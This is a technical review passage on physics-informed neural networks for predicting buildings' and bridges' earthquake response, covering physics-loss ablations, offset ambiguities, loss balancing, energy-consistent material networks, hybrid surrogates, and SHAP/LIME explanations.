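An ablation measures what the physics term contributes by removing it and leaving everything else unchanged. In their 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network without the physics loss on the same ten records, and it did clearly worse over the 90 test records. On four records that they plotted, the correlations were 0.95, 0.92, 0.87 and 0.61 with the physics loss, and 0.60, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.37 without it. The steel-frame comparison is nearly an ablation too, but the ordinary LSTM lacked the second network and the extra ground motions as well as the physics loss. Liu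 and colleagues also report that their network was more accurate than a regular LSTM trained without the physics loss.

*Physics-informed Multiple-Input Operators for efficient dynamic response prediction of structures* (2025) reports a cleaner ablation for bridge loading. Its neural operator predicts how a truss-like steel structure moves as a wheel load crosses it. The researchers trained the same network with and without an equilibrium penalty, keeping the number of training passes, the learning rate and the share of training data the same. The penalty lowered the error but made training take nearly 14 times as long. The structure was elastic, and its mass, damping and stiffness matrices were known exactly, so the result may not carry over to a building that yields.

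These experiments suggest that a physics loss does help when training data are scarce. But part of the benefit may have little to do with mechanics. Let e_x, e_v and e_g be the errors in the predicted displacement, velocity and force. The true response satisfies both equations (apart from small finite-difference errors), so subtracting it from the prediction leaves

v̂ − D x̂ = e_v − D e_x

D v̂ + ĝ + Γ·a_g = D e_v + e_g.

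On a record with full data, the physics loss depends only on the prediction errors and their slopes. It adds no information about the structure and mostly discourages errors that change sharply from one time step to the next. Researchers could get much the same effect without the equations of motion by penalizing differences between the predicted slopes and those in the training data. A useful further ablation would compare the physics loss with this simpler penalty.

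PhyLSTM arguably makes more use of mechanics than PhyULSTM. Its second network learns a force law from the records with known responses, and the physics loss requires the same law to balance the forces in the extra ground motions. PhyULSTM's 50 extra records in the Bouc–Wen test constrain the predictions much less, because ĝ is a free output and can balance any motion the network predicts.

Zhang and colleagues also present it as an advantage that PhyLSTM predicts the restoring force without being trained on force data. This is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone with a good velocity prediction, even from an ordinary LSTM, can differentiate it to get the acceleration a and then compute the force from g = −a − Γ·a_g.

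### Errors that cost nothing

From the two error equations, the physics loss is zero whenever e_v = D e_x and e_g = −D e_v. When the force is a free output, the physics loss alone therefore does not restrict the displacement. A network can predict any displacement history, however wrong, with zero physics loss if it also predicts the matching velocity and the force that makes the sum zero. The earlier model that always predicts zero movement is one example.

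The data loss has to supply the restriction, and with full data it does. With accelerations alone, the data term is |D v̂ − a|², which is zero whenever D e_v = 0. The velocity can then be wrong by any constant q, and the displacement by

e_x = p + q·t,

where p is a fixed offset and q·t a steady drift. Anyone who integrates an acceleration twice meets the same two unknown constants.

Zhang and colleagues' oscillator makes a convenient example. Suppose that at some instant the true displacement is 0.10 metres and the velocity 0.2 metres per second. The true force per unit of mass is

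g = 1·0.2 + 20·0.10 + 200·0.10³ = 2.4.

Suppose a network predicts every displacement 0.05 metres too low but gets the velocity and force right. At this instant it outputs a displacement of 0.05, a velocity of 0.2 and a force of 2.4. If the true displacements one step earlier and later are 0.09 and 0.11 metres, the predicted ones are 0.04 and 0.06, and the slope is still 0.2. The predicted acceleration is correct and a force of 2.4 balances it, so every term in the acceleration-only loss is zero.

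But a spring stretched by 0.05 metres, in a mass moving at this speed, would give

g = 1·0.2 + 20·0.05 + 200·0.05³ = 1.225.

The predicted force is about twice what this spring can exert at the predicted displacement, yet the training objective scores the prediction as perfect. The correlation coefficient would not reveal the error either, because constant offsets do not change it.

PhyULSTM's offsets in the acceleration-only test were evidently not large, because large offsets would have raised its mean peak error well above 4.37%. The relative L2 error of about 21% is consistent with either a small offset or a slight error in timing. The loss does not explain why the offsets stayed limited. A more likely reason is the network's initial values. The last layer usually adds a trainable constant to each output, and this constant normally starts at zero. Changing the constant for displacement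 does not change the acceleration-only loss, so training leaves it at its initial value. This effect is fairly dependable, but it is not guaranteed for another network.

The ambiguity matters most for permanent displacement, which engineers use to judge whether a building is worth repairing. Once the shaking has stopped and the building is still, v, a and a_g are all zero, so the equation of motion gives g = 0 whether the building stands upright or leans by 5 centimetres. The physics loss therefore cannot distinguish between these two final states.

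### Fixing the offset

A constitutive equation, which relates force to deformation, removes the ambiguity for the oscillator. Instead of letting the network choose ĝ, the researcher computes the force from the predicted displacement and velocity:

residual = D v̂ + c·v̂ + k₁·x̂ + k₂·x̂³ + a_g

In the example, the residual becomes 1.225 − 2.4 = −1.175, so the squared penalty for the shifted prediction is about 1.4. The bridge-loading study used the elastic version of this idea, with a known stiffness matrix.

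For most real structures, though, nobody knows the constitutive equation well. *Physics-informed long short-term memory network with data folding* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) predicts how soil layers alter earthquake shaking. Its physics loss only requires displacement, velocity and acceleration to agree with one another. It leaves out the equation of motion because the mass, damping and internal forces that equation needs are "inaccessible in practice". Biswas and Yadav likewise dropped the physics terms when they moved to recordings from a real hotel.

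Even when the constitutive equation is known, it gives less protection against a constant offset in the predicted displacement if the structure yields. In the Bouc–Wen model, displacement affects the force only through λ·k·x, because r depends on velocity and its own past. The members of Zhang and colleagues' steel frame keep 2.5% of their stiffness after yielding. With λ = 0.025, an offset changes the force by one fortieth as much as it would in an elastic structure, so the squared penalty is 1,600 times smaller. With λ = 0, the offset has no effect on the force. The penalty is therefore weakest for structures that lose the most stiffness when they yield, which are also the most likely to end up leaning.

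Initial conditions are a cheaper fix. A building that starts at rest in its original position has x = 0 and v = 0 at the first step, which forces both p and q to be zero. *Solving the Elastic Wave Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes separate penalties for initial and boundary conditions, which are there to make the solution unique. Researchers can also have the network predict velocity and add it up from zero to get displacement, as Biswas and Yadav do in their Bouc–Wen test. The penalty of Ishikawa and colleagues, which adds up velocity from the first step, fixes the starting displacement but not a constant error in velocity. (Some networks satisfy the starting conditions by construction, with no penalty at all.)

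Correct initial conditions remove the ambiguity in theory, but the predicted displacement remains very sensitive to small acceleration errors. A constant error of 0.00004 metres per second squared lasting 50 seconds produces a displacement error of 5 centimetres, yet its squared penalty is less than two billionths. Real accelerometers have slow errors like this, so analysts usually filter out the slowest motion before integrating. Zhang and colleagues removed motion below 0.1 Hz from their recorded data. Such a filter also removes any permanent displacement, so the "true" response used for training and testing no longer contains it. The initial conditions can also be wrong, for instance when an aftershock hits a building that is already leaning.

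*DANTE* (2026) presents a method for turning measurements from fibre-optic cables into ground velocity. The cable records how velocity varies along its length, so it does not record motion common to the whole cable. The paper proposes to recover this motion by penalising the mismatch between the measured and predicted variation along the cable, but the penalty cannot recover it because the common motion has no effect on that variation. A further penalty, based on the wave equation, only narrows the missing motion to a constant plus a steady trend, which must be determined from the velocity data used in training.

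### Why training goes wrong

Even a well-chosen physics loss may be hard to minimise. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues showed this in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021) for PINNs, networks that take in a position and a time, return the solution of one equation there, and are trained mainly to satisfy that equation. In one test, a wave moved at a constant speed without changing shape. The networks did well when the wave was slow, but the relative error approached 100% once the speed parameter passed about 10.

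The networks could represent the right answer. When the researchers started with a slow wave and raised the speed gradually, or trained on one short stretch of time after another, the error fell by a factor of ten to a hundred. They concluded that the physics penalty had made the objective difficult to minimise. Surrogates for buildings usually have response data to guide training, so they tend to fail less badly, but they face similar difficulties.

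The loss terms compete with one another. Suppose Zhang and colleagues' oscillator swings at its natural frequency with an amplitude of 0.1 metres. Its velocity then peaks at about 0.45 metres per second and its acceleration at about 2 metres per second squared. A 10% error in displacement adds 0.0001 to the squared loss, while the same percentage error adds 0.002 in velocity and 0.04 in force. With equal weights and unscaled data, the force error therefore counts 400 times as much as the error in displacement, the quantity engineers usually want.

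Buildings make the imbalance worse because they vibrate at several frequencies at once. The three-storey steel frame has natural frequencies of 1.02, 3.61 and 8.32 Hz. For the same displacement, its third mode of vibration produces about 67 times the acceleration of the first, and about 4,400 times the squared penalty. Mathematicians call equations stiff when they mix fast and slow behaviour like this. *Beyond Data-Driven* (Labeb, Sallam and colleagues, 2026), a review of PINNs across several sciences, warns that either the slow or the fast processes can dominate training on such systems, so that the network neglects the others.

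Networks also tend to learn slow variations first and fast ones late or badly, which is known as spectral bias. The finite differences add another error. At 20 samples per second, the formula for D underestimates the slope of a 2 Hz vibration by about 6% and that of a 5 Hz vibration by 36%. The true response therefore has a nonzero physics loss, which penalizes a network for reproducing the high frequencies correctly. This problem is small in the oscillator tests, where Biswas and Yadav found that nearly all of the response lay below 2 Hz. It matters more for floor accelerations in a real building, where higher modes contribute a larger share.

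### Balancing the terms

Several recent studies delay the physics loss so that the network first learns something from the data. Ishikawa and colleagues add theirs after 50 of 1,000 training passes, with a weight of 0.000005. *DANTE* raises its physics weights from zero over the first 200 passes, to final values of 0.10 and 0.05. These weights are a poor measure of how strongly each study relies on physics, because the right weight depends on the units and on whether the penalty is a sum or an average over time steps.

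Wu and colleagues set some of the loss weights from measured errors. For the first quarter of training, they use only the data loss and record the size of the errors in displacement, velocity and acceleration. They then weight the displacement and velocity terms so that all three contribute about equally. On simulated soil response, about 98% of the network's normalised errors were within ±2%. That figure reflects the whole design, including packing several time steps together to speed up the LSTM, so it does not measure the gain from the weights.

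Other schemes adjust the weights throughout training. *Breaking the Precision Ceiling in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) does this for a vibrating beam, using a rule based on the logarithm of each term's size so that no single term dominates. Balancing the terms matters here because the beam equation contains a fourth derivative in space, so halving the wavelength of a ripple multiplies that derivative by 16 and its squared penalty by 256. Some researchers make the weights trainable, but they must prevent training from freely lowering a weight to zero, which would remove the physics from the objective.

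Better loss weights can help a network satisfy the equations in its training objective. They cannot correct an offset that those equations do not penalize, because a zero penalty remains zero at any weight.

Another approach is to use a smaller system of equations. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that putting a large structural model into the loss can make a network inaccurate and hard to train. In *FE reduced-order model-informed neural operator for structural dynamic response prediction*, they replaced the large model with a reduced one that describes the motion through a few dominant patterns. On cantilever beams, their method was up to 100 times as accurate as a PINN and up to 1,000 times as fast. They also switched to a Fourier neural operator, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reduced model.

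The computation needed for training remains an obstacle for detailed models. *A Scoping Review of Physics Informed Machine Learning for Wave Propagation Modeling* (Rincón-Cardeño, Pérez-Bernal and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 studies in seismology and lists computational demands, inconsistent benchmarks and the difficulty of extending to three dimensions among the main limitations. The bridge-loading researchers also ran into computational limits when they moved from their 56-node test structure to a model of a real railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium. With 1,882 nodes and six movements at each, the mass, damping and stiffness matrices have 11,292 rows and columns, and they judged it infeasible to check equilibrium throughout training. They trained one version of the network on data from just 179 nodes, with no physics loss, and then used the structural equations to calculate the motion of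 the rest.

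## Building mechanics into the network

A physics loss stops acting when training ends. A hard constraint is a property that a network has whatever its weights, so it also holds for earthquakes unlike any in the training data. The starting conditions of a building make a simple example. Suppose a network N takes in the time t, and the program calculates the displacement as

x̂(t) = t²·N(t).

This formula and its slope are both zero at t = 0, so the predicted motion starts from rest in the original position even with an untrained N.

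Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, give a more general recipe, which is to end the network with a fixed layer that can only produce allowed answers. To keep a prediction between two limits, the layer can compute

ŷ = (1 − s)·y_min + s·y_max,

where s comes from the earlier layers and a squashing function keeps it between 0 and 1. They designed these layers for locating eyes and noses in photographs and for controlling a car that follows another, but the same layer could keep the force in a storey within the ±5 meganewtons that its columns are supposed to carry. If the columns can really carry 6, though, the network can never predict it, however many training examples show it.

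### Curves that can only rise

Engineers often know the direction of an effect but not its size. More force on a cracked wall, for instance, does not repair it. A network with one input x and one hidden layer computes

y = Σ wⱼ·A(sⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where w, s and b are adjustable numbers and A is the activation function, a fixed curve that makes the network nonlinear. The slope of the output is

dy/dx = Σ wⱼ·sⱼ·A′(sⱼ·x + bⱼ).

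If no wⱼ or sⱼ is negative and A never falls, every term in the sum is zero or positive, so y cannot fall as x grows. Each extra layer only multiplies in more non-negative factors. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) credits the early results on such monotone networks to Sill (1998) and Daniels and Velikova (2010). It also notes that the condition is stricter than necessary, because some networks with negative weights are monotone too.

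The choice of A limits which curves the network can fit. The most common activation, ReLU, is zero for negative inputs and equal to its input for positive ones. It is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and a network built from ReLUs and non-negative weights is convex as well. But the force in a yielding column rises steeply at first and then levels off. Take a column that yields at 1 centimetre, holds a constant force after that, and is pushed to 5 centimetres. The best convex approximation to this curve is a straight line that misses by 40% of the column's strength at three points, including zero displacement, and more data or training would not reduce this error.

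*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) shows that a network with at least four layers can approximate any monotone function as closely as desired if it alternates ReLU with its mirror image, which bends the other way. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves that some monotone functions need far more neurons when the weights cannot be negative, so such networks may still need to be large.

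Requiring the force to be monotone would also be wrong for a column that loses strength within a single push, the kind of deterioration most likely to cause collapse. *A Differentiable Framework for Inverse Identification of Heterogeneous Cohesive Laws* (2026), which models cracks, constrains the damage instead. One network gives the elastic energy of the crack and is convex in the crack opening. Another gives a measure of damage between 0 and 1 that never falls as the force driving the damage rises. The force across the crack can then decrease as damage accumulates, while both networks still satisfy their constraints.

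### Materials that cannot create energy

A yielding column stores some of the work done on it and turns the rest into heat. Let x be its displacement and u the permanent part of that displacement, so that only x − u stretches the spring. The stored energy ψ depends on both. For an ordinary spring of stiffness k it is ½·k·(x − u)². A model derived from an energy potential does not predict the force separately, but calculates it as the slope of ψ:

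h = ∂ψ/∂x

The same energy also gives the force that drives permanent displacement, f = −∂ψ/∂u. By the chain rule, the stored energy changes at the rate h·v − f·(du/dt). Rearranged, this is

h·v = dψ/dt + D, with D = f·(du/dt).

The left side is the rate at which the surroundings do work on the column, and D is the rate at which energy turns into heat. If D is never negative, the column can never give back more energy than it has stored. With a stiffness of 10 meganewtons per metre and yielding at 2 centimetres, pushing the column to 10 centimetres takes 18 kilojoules. The column stores 2 kilojoules of this, which is the most it can return. A column modelled by an unconstrained network might return 5, and a simulated building with such columns could keep swaying harder after the ground stopped shaking.

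To make D non-negative, the model gets du/dt from a second function φ, called the dissipation potential:

du/dt = dφ/df

If φ is convex and has its minimum at f = 0, its slope is never negative for positive f and never positive for negative f, so D, the product of f and the slope, is never negative. The survey *AI Meets Plasticity* (2026) points out that convexity alone is not enough. For example, φ = (f − 1)² is convex, but at f = ½ its slope is −1 and D is −½, so the material creates energy.

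An input-convex network, a design that Amos, Xu and Kolter published in 2017, can represent φ. Its activation has to be convex and non-decreasing, and the weights after the first layer cannot be negative. The first-layer weights can have either sign, because a convex function of a weighted sum is still convex. Subtracting f times the network's slope at f = 0 from the output then puts the minimum at f = 0.

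### From trained to guaranteed

*Thermodynamics-based Artificial Neural Networks for constitutive modeling* (Masi, Stefanou and colleagues, 2020) introduced an influential early version of this approach. Its networks describe a small piece of material, with stress (force per unit area) and strain (relative stretch) in place of h and x. One subnetwork predicts how the internal variables change and another predicts the energy. The program differentiates the energy to get the stress, so the energy balance above holds by construction.

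The network by Masi and colleagues does not guarantee that the dissipation D is non-negative. D is only "trained to be positive or zero", and the network that predicts the internal variables is unconstrained, so D could become negative outside the training range. Masi and colleagues nevertheless present their predictions as thermodynamically consistent even for unseen data. They also needed the energy and dissipation as training data, which are easy to get from detailed simulations but only sometimes available from laboratory tests.

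Training on slopes caused a further problem. Adjusting the weights requires the second derivative of the activation, which is zero for ReLU almost everywhere. The researchers trained a small network to learn x² and its slope, 2x, together. The combined average error was about 0.15 with ReLU and 0.000006 with a squared ReLU. Squared ReLU had an advantage because it resembles x², but the failure of plain ReLU is an obstacle for any model that calculates forces as slopes.

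Newer material networks also guarantee the sign of D. *A generalized dual potential for inelastic Constitutive Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does so with an architecture that includes, as special cases, the standard von Mises model for metals and the standard Drucker–Prager model for soils and concrete. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) passes the output of a convex network through a monotone one and keeps the guarantee. *A Convex Route to Thermoelasticity* (2026) extends the approach to materials that heat up as they deform. Some newer work still covers only elastic behaviour. *Mixture of Polyconvex Neural Potentials for Parametric Hyperelasticity* (2026), for example, combines several convex energies and predicts stress more dependably than a single convex network does for 3D-printed materials outside the training data.

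### Lawful and still wrong

Suppose a model halves the strength of the column above, so that the column yields at 1 centimetre instead of 2. Pushing it to 10 centimetres then takes 9.5 kilojoules, of which 0.5 is stored and 9 becomes heat. The energy balance is exact and D is never negative, but the force at 10 centimetres is half its true value, and the model would probably predict far too much drift for a building with these columns. Conservation of energy requires only that the work put in equal the energy stored plus the heat, so the column's strength has to come from data or from another model.

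*A Hierarchy of Thermodynamic Learning Frameworks for Inelastic Constitutive Modeling* (Jones and Fuhg, 2026) gives a more realistic example, comparing three ways of guaranteeing non-negative dissipation in networks of nearly equal size. The training data came from detailed simulations of an aluminium alloy, a silicone filled with glass beads, and a metal made of many crystals, each put through 256 histories of cyclic loading. All three methods predicted the stress in unseen histories well, but their predictions of dissipation differed considerably. For the alloy, none predicted zero dissipation while the material was elastic.

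Jones and Fuhg found no obvious cause such as mismatched units. They suspect that the stress data leave part of the internal variables undetermined. For example, if the column model had an extra internal variable w, with its own stored energy that does not depend on x, the force h = ∂ψ/∂x would be unchanged. As w decayed, the stored energy would fall and D would rise by the same amount, so the balance would still hold, and no measurement of force or displacement could reveal the extra heat. An engineer who used such a model to estimate how much energy a column had absorbed, as some damage measures require, might get a very wrong answer even though the model predicted stress very well.

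A guarantee can also make the fit worse. In Jones and Fuhg's tests, the most tightly constrained method did slightly worse than the others on the alloy, the only one of the three materials that switches sharply between elastic and plastic behaviour. The effect is starker in *Predicting the Mechanical Properties of Biopolymer Gels Using Neural Networks* (2021), which deliberately distorted a set of energy data so that it was no longer convex. An ordinary network reproduced the distorted data, while one trained with a convexity requirement returned a convex energy anyway. The requirement would usefully correct faulty data, but it would also hide non-convexity that the material really had.

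### From a piece of steel to a building

Material networks replace only the hysteresis rule inside a nonlinear time-history analysis. The finite-element program still has to step through the record and balance the forces at every step, so engineers lose most of the speed that makes surrogates attractive. They can still trace the load path, because each network represents a real piece of the structure.

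A cheaper option is to let one network represent a whole member or storey. In *Neural Network-Based Modeling of Hysteretic Systems*, Shafiei Dizaji (2026) reviews two decades of networks that contain classical hysteresis rules. The Prandtl network is the easiest to picture. Each of its hidden units works like a small spring attached to a block that slips at a set force, so the unit remembers how far it has slipped. Adding many units with different slip forces gives a smooth hysteresis loop. If the weights are non-negative, the total dissipation is

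D = Σ wⱼ·Dⱼ,

a sum of terms that are never negative. The memory and the energy loss are both built in.

*On architectural choices for interpretability and thermodynamic consistency* (2026) uses the same sum for networks that contain complete material models instead of springs and sliding blocks. Non-negative weights are not enough to make these networks thermodynamically consistent. In some of the architectures compared, each stress component has its own weights, so there is no natural way to add up the dissipation. Only one design kept both the energy consistent and the dissipation non-negative.

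A basic Prandtl network is built from springs with sliding blocks, which do not wear out, so it repeats the same loop in every cycle. A concrete column that weakens with each cycle needs one of the more flexible designs, and engineers must then recheck which guarantees still hold.

### A rough simulation first

For a fast surrogate of a whole building, researchers more often run a cheap physical model first and let a network turn its answer into a better one. Kim and colleagues describe their method as correcting the discrepancy between a simplified model and the full simulation. In formula, it is

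ground motion → simplified model → rough response → Fourier neural operator → final response.

The neural operator takes the rough displacement histories and the time as input, but not the ground motion. Training minimizes the relative L2 error against the full simulation and uses no physics loss.

Kim and colleagues tested a neural operator with three simplified physical models on a simulated five-storey building. Each floor has a mass of 30 tonnes, and the storeys follow the Bouc–Wen model, yield at 1 centimetre and keep 10% of their stiffness afterwards. The first simplified model kept every storey elastic, the second kept the yielding but allowed only the two slowest patterns of vibration, and the third solved the full equations with time steps of 0.3 seconds instead of 0.01. After training on 400 simulations with random shaking, the relative L2 errors over the storeys were 48 to 58%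 with the elastic model, 70 to 72% with the two patterns, and 64 to 65% with the long time steps. Without a physical model, the neural operator had an error of about 96%, barely below the 100% error from predicting no movement at all.

They used the elastic model again for two more detailed structures. One was the Auburn Ravine bridge, a six-span concrete bridge 166 metres long, shaken by artificial ground motions. The other was a nine-storey steel frame, shaken by recorded earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 7. The errors below are averages over ten training runs, with ranges across the storeys or piers.

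| Simulated structure | Training / validation / test records | Error without physical model | Error with elastic model first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-storey building | 400 / 100 / 200 | 96–97% | 48–58% |
| Auburn Ravine bridge | 600 / 100 / 300 | 63–64% | 48–50% |
| Nine-storey steel frame | 600 / 100 / 300 | 23–26% | 17–21% |

The elastic model helped in every case. For the five-storey building, Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the training set and the number of layers, and the model still helped, most of all when data were scarce. The errors are still large, and they note that the method misjudged the extreme peak displacements of the top storey. A last step, which used linear regression to blend the rough and final responses, changed the errors by at most a few percentage points and slightly increased them for the bridge.

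Part of the gain may come from a weakness in the comparison. For the bridge, the Fourier layers adjust only the 40 slowest components of the signal. In a 30-second record, these reach about 1.3 Hz, but the bridge sways at 2.6 Hz. Faster components pass only through operations that treat each time step separately, and these can hardly reproduce a vibration that builds up over several cycles. The neural operator alone was therefore poorly suited to predicting the bridge's main vibration, which the elastic model provided directly. For the steel frame, which sways at 0.44 Hz, the layers reached 2 Hz, and the operator alone did much better. Rerunning the bridge test with more Fourier components would show how much the elastic model contributes beyond compensating for this limit.

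Kim and colleagues also give no error for the elastic model without the network, and that error could be small. Dividing the absolute errors by the relative ones shows that the roof of the steel frame typically moved about 2.4 centimetres, or less than 0.1% of the frame's height. Even if the peaks were several times larger, most of the earthquakes probably left the frame nearly elastic. An elastic model with the right stiffness would be almost exact for those records, and adding the network might have made the predictions worse.

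### Other places for the mechanics

Yang and colleagues use their reduced model during training instead of before prediction. They find its patterns of motion by proper orthogonal decomposition, which identifies the shapes that account for most of the movement in a set of responses. They say in their summary that the resulting equations ensure physically consistent predictions, but they also list the "physical loss" among the settings that users need to tune. This suggests that training only penalizes violations of the equations, which does not guarantee consistent predictions for a new load. A penalty on the reduced equations also does not measure any force imbalance that does not act along the chosen patterns.

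*Mechanics-informed transformer-GCN for structural dynamic response prediction* (2025) changes the network's architecture. Its graph network replaces the usual table of which points are connected with the structure's stiffness matrix, which also records how strongly they are connected. Its transformer includes mode superposition, which adds up the separate vibration patterns of an elastic structure. The method was accurate on a simulated five-storey frame and ran about ten times faster than finite-element analysis. But it only computes linear response, in which doubling the shaking doubles the movement, so it doesn't speed up the slower analyses in earthquake engineering.

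Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Struct-WNO*, put the mechanics last. A neural operator based on wavelets, which are short bursts of vibration, first predicts the nonlinear displacements. The program then treats the nonlinear part as an extra load on an elastic structure. For a single mass, the usual form of this trick is

m·a + c·v + k·x = −m·a_g + (c·v + k·x − h),

where the bracket is the difference between the elastic force and the real one. Standard formulas solve the left side one vibration pattern at a time. The researchers tested the method on simulations and on laboratory data from a frame building and a capacitor voltage transformer, a piece of substation equipment. The last step can make the predicted motion balance the predicted load, but the load itself still comes from the network.

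Physics-informed inputs add mechanics to the data without changing the network or the training objective. Researchers calculate how a range of single masses on elastic springs, each with a different natural period, would respond to the earthquake, and stack the response histories into an image. An image-recognition network then uses this image to predict the response of the yielding building. The image shows when the shaking is strong and at which frequencies, so the network does not have to learn resonance from raw accelerations. Researchers can fine-tune the trained network for a different structure with a small dataset.

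| Method | Guaranteed | Only encouraged | Lost if the built-in physics is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy-based material networks with convex dissipation | No energy creation in the material | Correct stiffness, strength and split between storage and heat | The ability to fit real behaviour outside the assumed form |
| Kim and colleagues | The rough response obeys the simplified equations | Everything about the final response | Much of the head start; the network must learn the missing motion from data |
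| Yang and colleagues | Apparently nothing for a new load | Agreement with the reduced equations | Any check on motion outside the chosen patterns |
| *Mechanics-informed transformer-GCN for structural dynamic response prediction* | The stiffness matrix sets how information passes between floors | Accurate elastic response | Validity after yielding, when the stiffness changes |
| Hu and colleagues | At most, balance between the motion and the predicted load | A correct nonlinear load | Accuracy, since a wrong load gives a balanced but wrong motion |
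| Physics-informed inputs | Correct elastic responses of the single masses | Everything about the building | Little, but the inputs contain no information about yielding |

### When the simplified model leaves out twisting

Many simplified models treat a building as a flat frame that sways in one direction. If the stiff walls are all on one side, the floors also rotate. Suppose the centre of a floor moves 3 centimetres relative to the floor below and the floor twists by 0.002 radians. Columns 10 metres from the centre move 5 centimetres on one side and 1 centimetre on the other. The flat model predicts 3 centimetres for all of them, so it underestimates drift by 40% for the columns at greatest risk.

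A network can recover the twisting only if the rough response still contains the necessary information. If the same ground motion causes both the swaying and the twisting, an elastic model preserves that information, because the shaking can be calculated from the model's response, mass, damping and stiffness. The network could in principle learn the twisting from full simulations of that building, but it would have to learn the twisting frequency from examples alone, without help from the mechanics. If the twisting comes from shaking in the other horizontal direction, which the flat model ignores, the information is missing from the input and no training can restore it. Kim and colleagues did not test such a case. Their simplified models left out yielding, fast vibration patterns or short time steps, but not a whole direction of movement.

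A flexible network can also hide a wrong physical model by making accurate predictions on familiar records. Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, call this "physics-misinformed machine learning". They propose adding the network's correction to the physical model's output, rather than letting the network replace that output, and restricting the correction so that it cannot imitate the physical model.

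Their example is a pendulum with a physical model that is valid only for small swings. The model responds only at the frequency at which it is driven, so the researchers built a correction that responds only at three times that frequency, five times, seven times and so on. With moderate driving, the correction reduced the error on new inputs from 12.45% to 6.25%. With strong driving, the physical model failed and the error stayed close to 90% even with the correction.

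Kuang and Lin regard the failure as a good result because it reveals that the physical model no longer applies, though an engineer who urgently needs a drift prediction may disagree. Their proof also covers only steady driving at a single frequency and a chosen strength, unlike any earthquake. A weaker check that works with any of these hybrids is to record how far the network moves each prediction from the simplified model's. A large correction in strong shaking may just mean the building has yielded, but a large correction in mild shaking, when an elastic model should be nearly right, suggests that the model has the wrong stiffness or omits something.

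## Explaining predictions, and models that can be read directly

Mechanical knowledge can rule out some impossible predictions, but it does not explain why a network predicts 2% drift for one building and 1% for its neighbour. Engineers can look for the reason by applying a separate method to the trained model, which produces a post-hoc explanation. They can also use a readable model, whose whole formula or curves they can inspect.

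### Sharing out a prediction

The most common post-hoc method in structural engineering is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which assigns each input a value for its contribution to a single prediction. These are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

Suppose a model predicts the strength of a concrete wall from its axial load and its reinforcement. Compared with the average prediction, the wall's axial load alone raises the predicted strength by 60 kN, its reinforcement alone by 100 kN, and both together by 200 kN. If axial load comes first, it adds 60 and reinforcement then adds 140. If reinforcement comes first, each adds 100. The Shapley values average the two orders:

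axial load: (60 + 100) / 2 = 80 kN

reinforcement: (140 + 100) / 2 = 120 kN

The separate effects add up to only 160 kN, and this method splits the remaining 40 kN evenly. Utkin and Konstantinov (2021), in *Ensembles of Random SHAPs*, give the general formula for n inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the model's prediction from those inputs alone. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before input i. The credits always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, and an input that never changes the prediction gets zero credit.

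With 12 inputs there are 4,096 subsets to evaluate, and with 25 there are more than 33 million. Most software therefore takes shortcuts. Utkin and Konstantinov's shortcut is to run SHAP many times, each time on a few randomly chosen inputs, and average the results. With five inputs at a time, each run needs only 32 subsets.

The harder problem is that a trained model cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill the gap, such as with zero, the average value, or values from other examples. Utkin and Konstantinov warn that the credits may be very sensitive to this choice and that none of the options has a strong justification.

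LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Utkin and Konstantinov note that two nearly identical cases can get very different explanations.

### From failure modes to retrofits

In 2020, Mangalathu, Hwang and Jeon trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify how reinforced-concrete columns and walls fail. They then used SHAP to rank the inputs by importance and to explain the failure mode predicted for individual members. An engineer could see, for example, whether a prediction of shear failure depended mainly on a column's proportions or on its reinforcement.

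In the research that Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues reviewed, nearly all the representative studies of materials and members used SHAP, as did more than 95% of those on whole structures. Most used no second method to check the SHAP results.

*Applications of artificial intelligence for explainability and uncertainty quantification for performance-based design* (Shabbir, 2025) presents Seismo-XAI, a web tool that extends explanation to design advice. A neural network predicts peak drift, peak acceleration and the total horizontal force at the base, and a set of rules converts these into a performance rating. The network was trained on data from 198,000 single masses on yielding springs, which represent low- and mid-rise buildings. Their periods ranged from 0.45 to 4 seconds and their strengths from 4 to 90% of their weight.

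SHAP and LIME both ranked strength as the building's most important property, followed by its natural period. Drift, acceleration and base force inevitably had high importance scores too, because the rules calculate the rating from them.

The tool also offers counterfactual explanations, the smallest input changes that would bring the prediction to a desired value. Shabbir translated the suggested changes in strength and period into thicker columns for two building models, then ran nonlinear time-history analyses with 15 earthquakes. In an asymmetric concrete building used as a benchmark by the European Laboratory for Structural Assessment, peak drift fell from 2.30% to 1.20%, and the rating rose from 38% to 50%, above the 45% that counts as "recommended". A three-storey model reached a rating of 53%.

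The drifts came from full simulations of the strengthened buildings, so they are good evidence that the retrofits work. But thicker columns would strengthen and stiffen almost any weak frame. To show that the counterfactuals help, Shabbir would have to compare them with retrofits that an engineer designed for the same buildings without the tool.

### Heat maps for images and records

A saliency map shows how much each part of an image or record influenced a prediction. Shabbir used saliency mapping on 330 images of concrete's internal structure, some from scans and others with artificial pores. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, sorted the specimens into high and low stress with 93.8% accuracy. The saliency method then worked backwards through the network to assign each pixel a share of the output.

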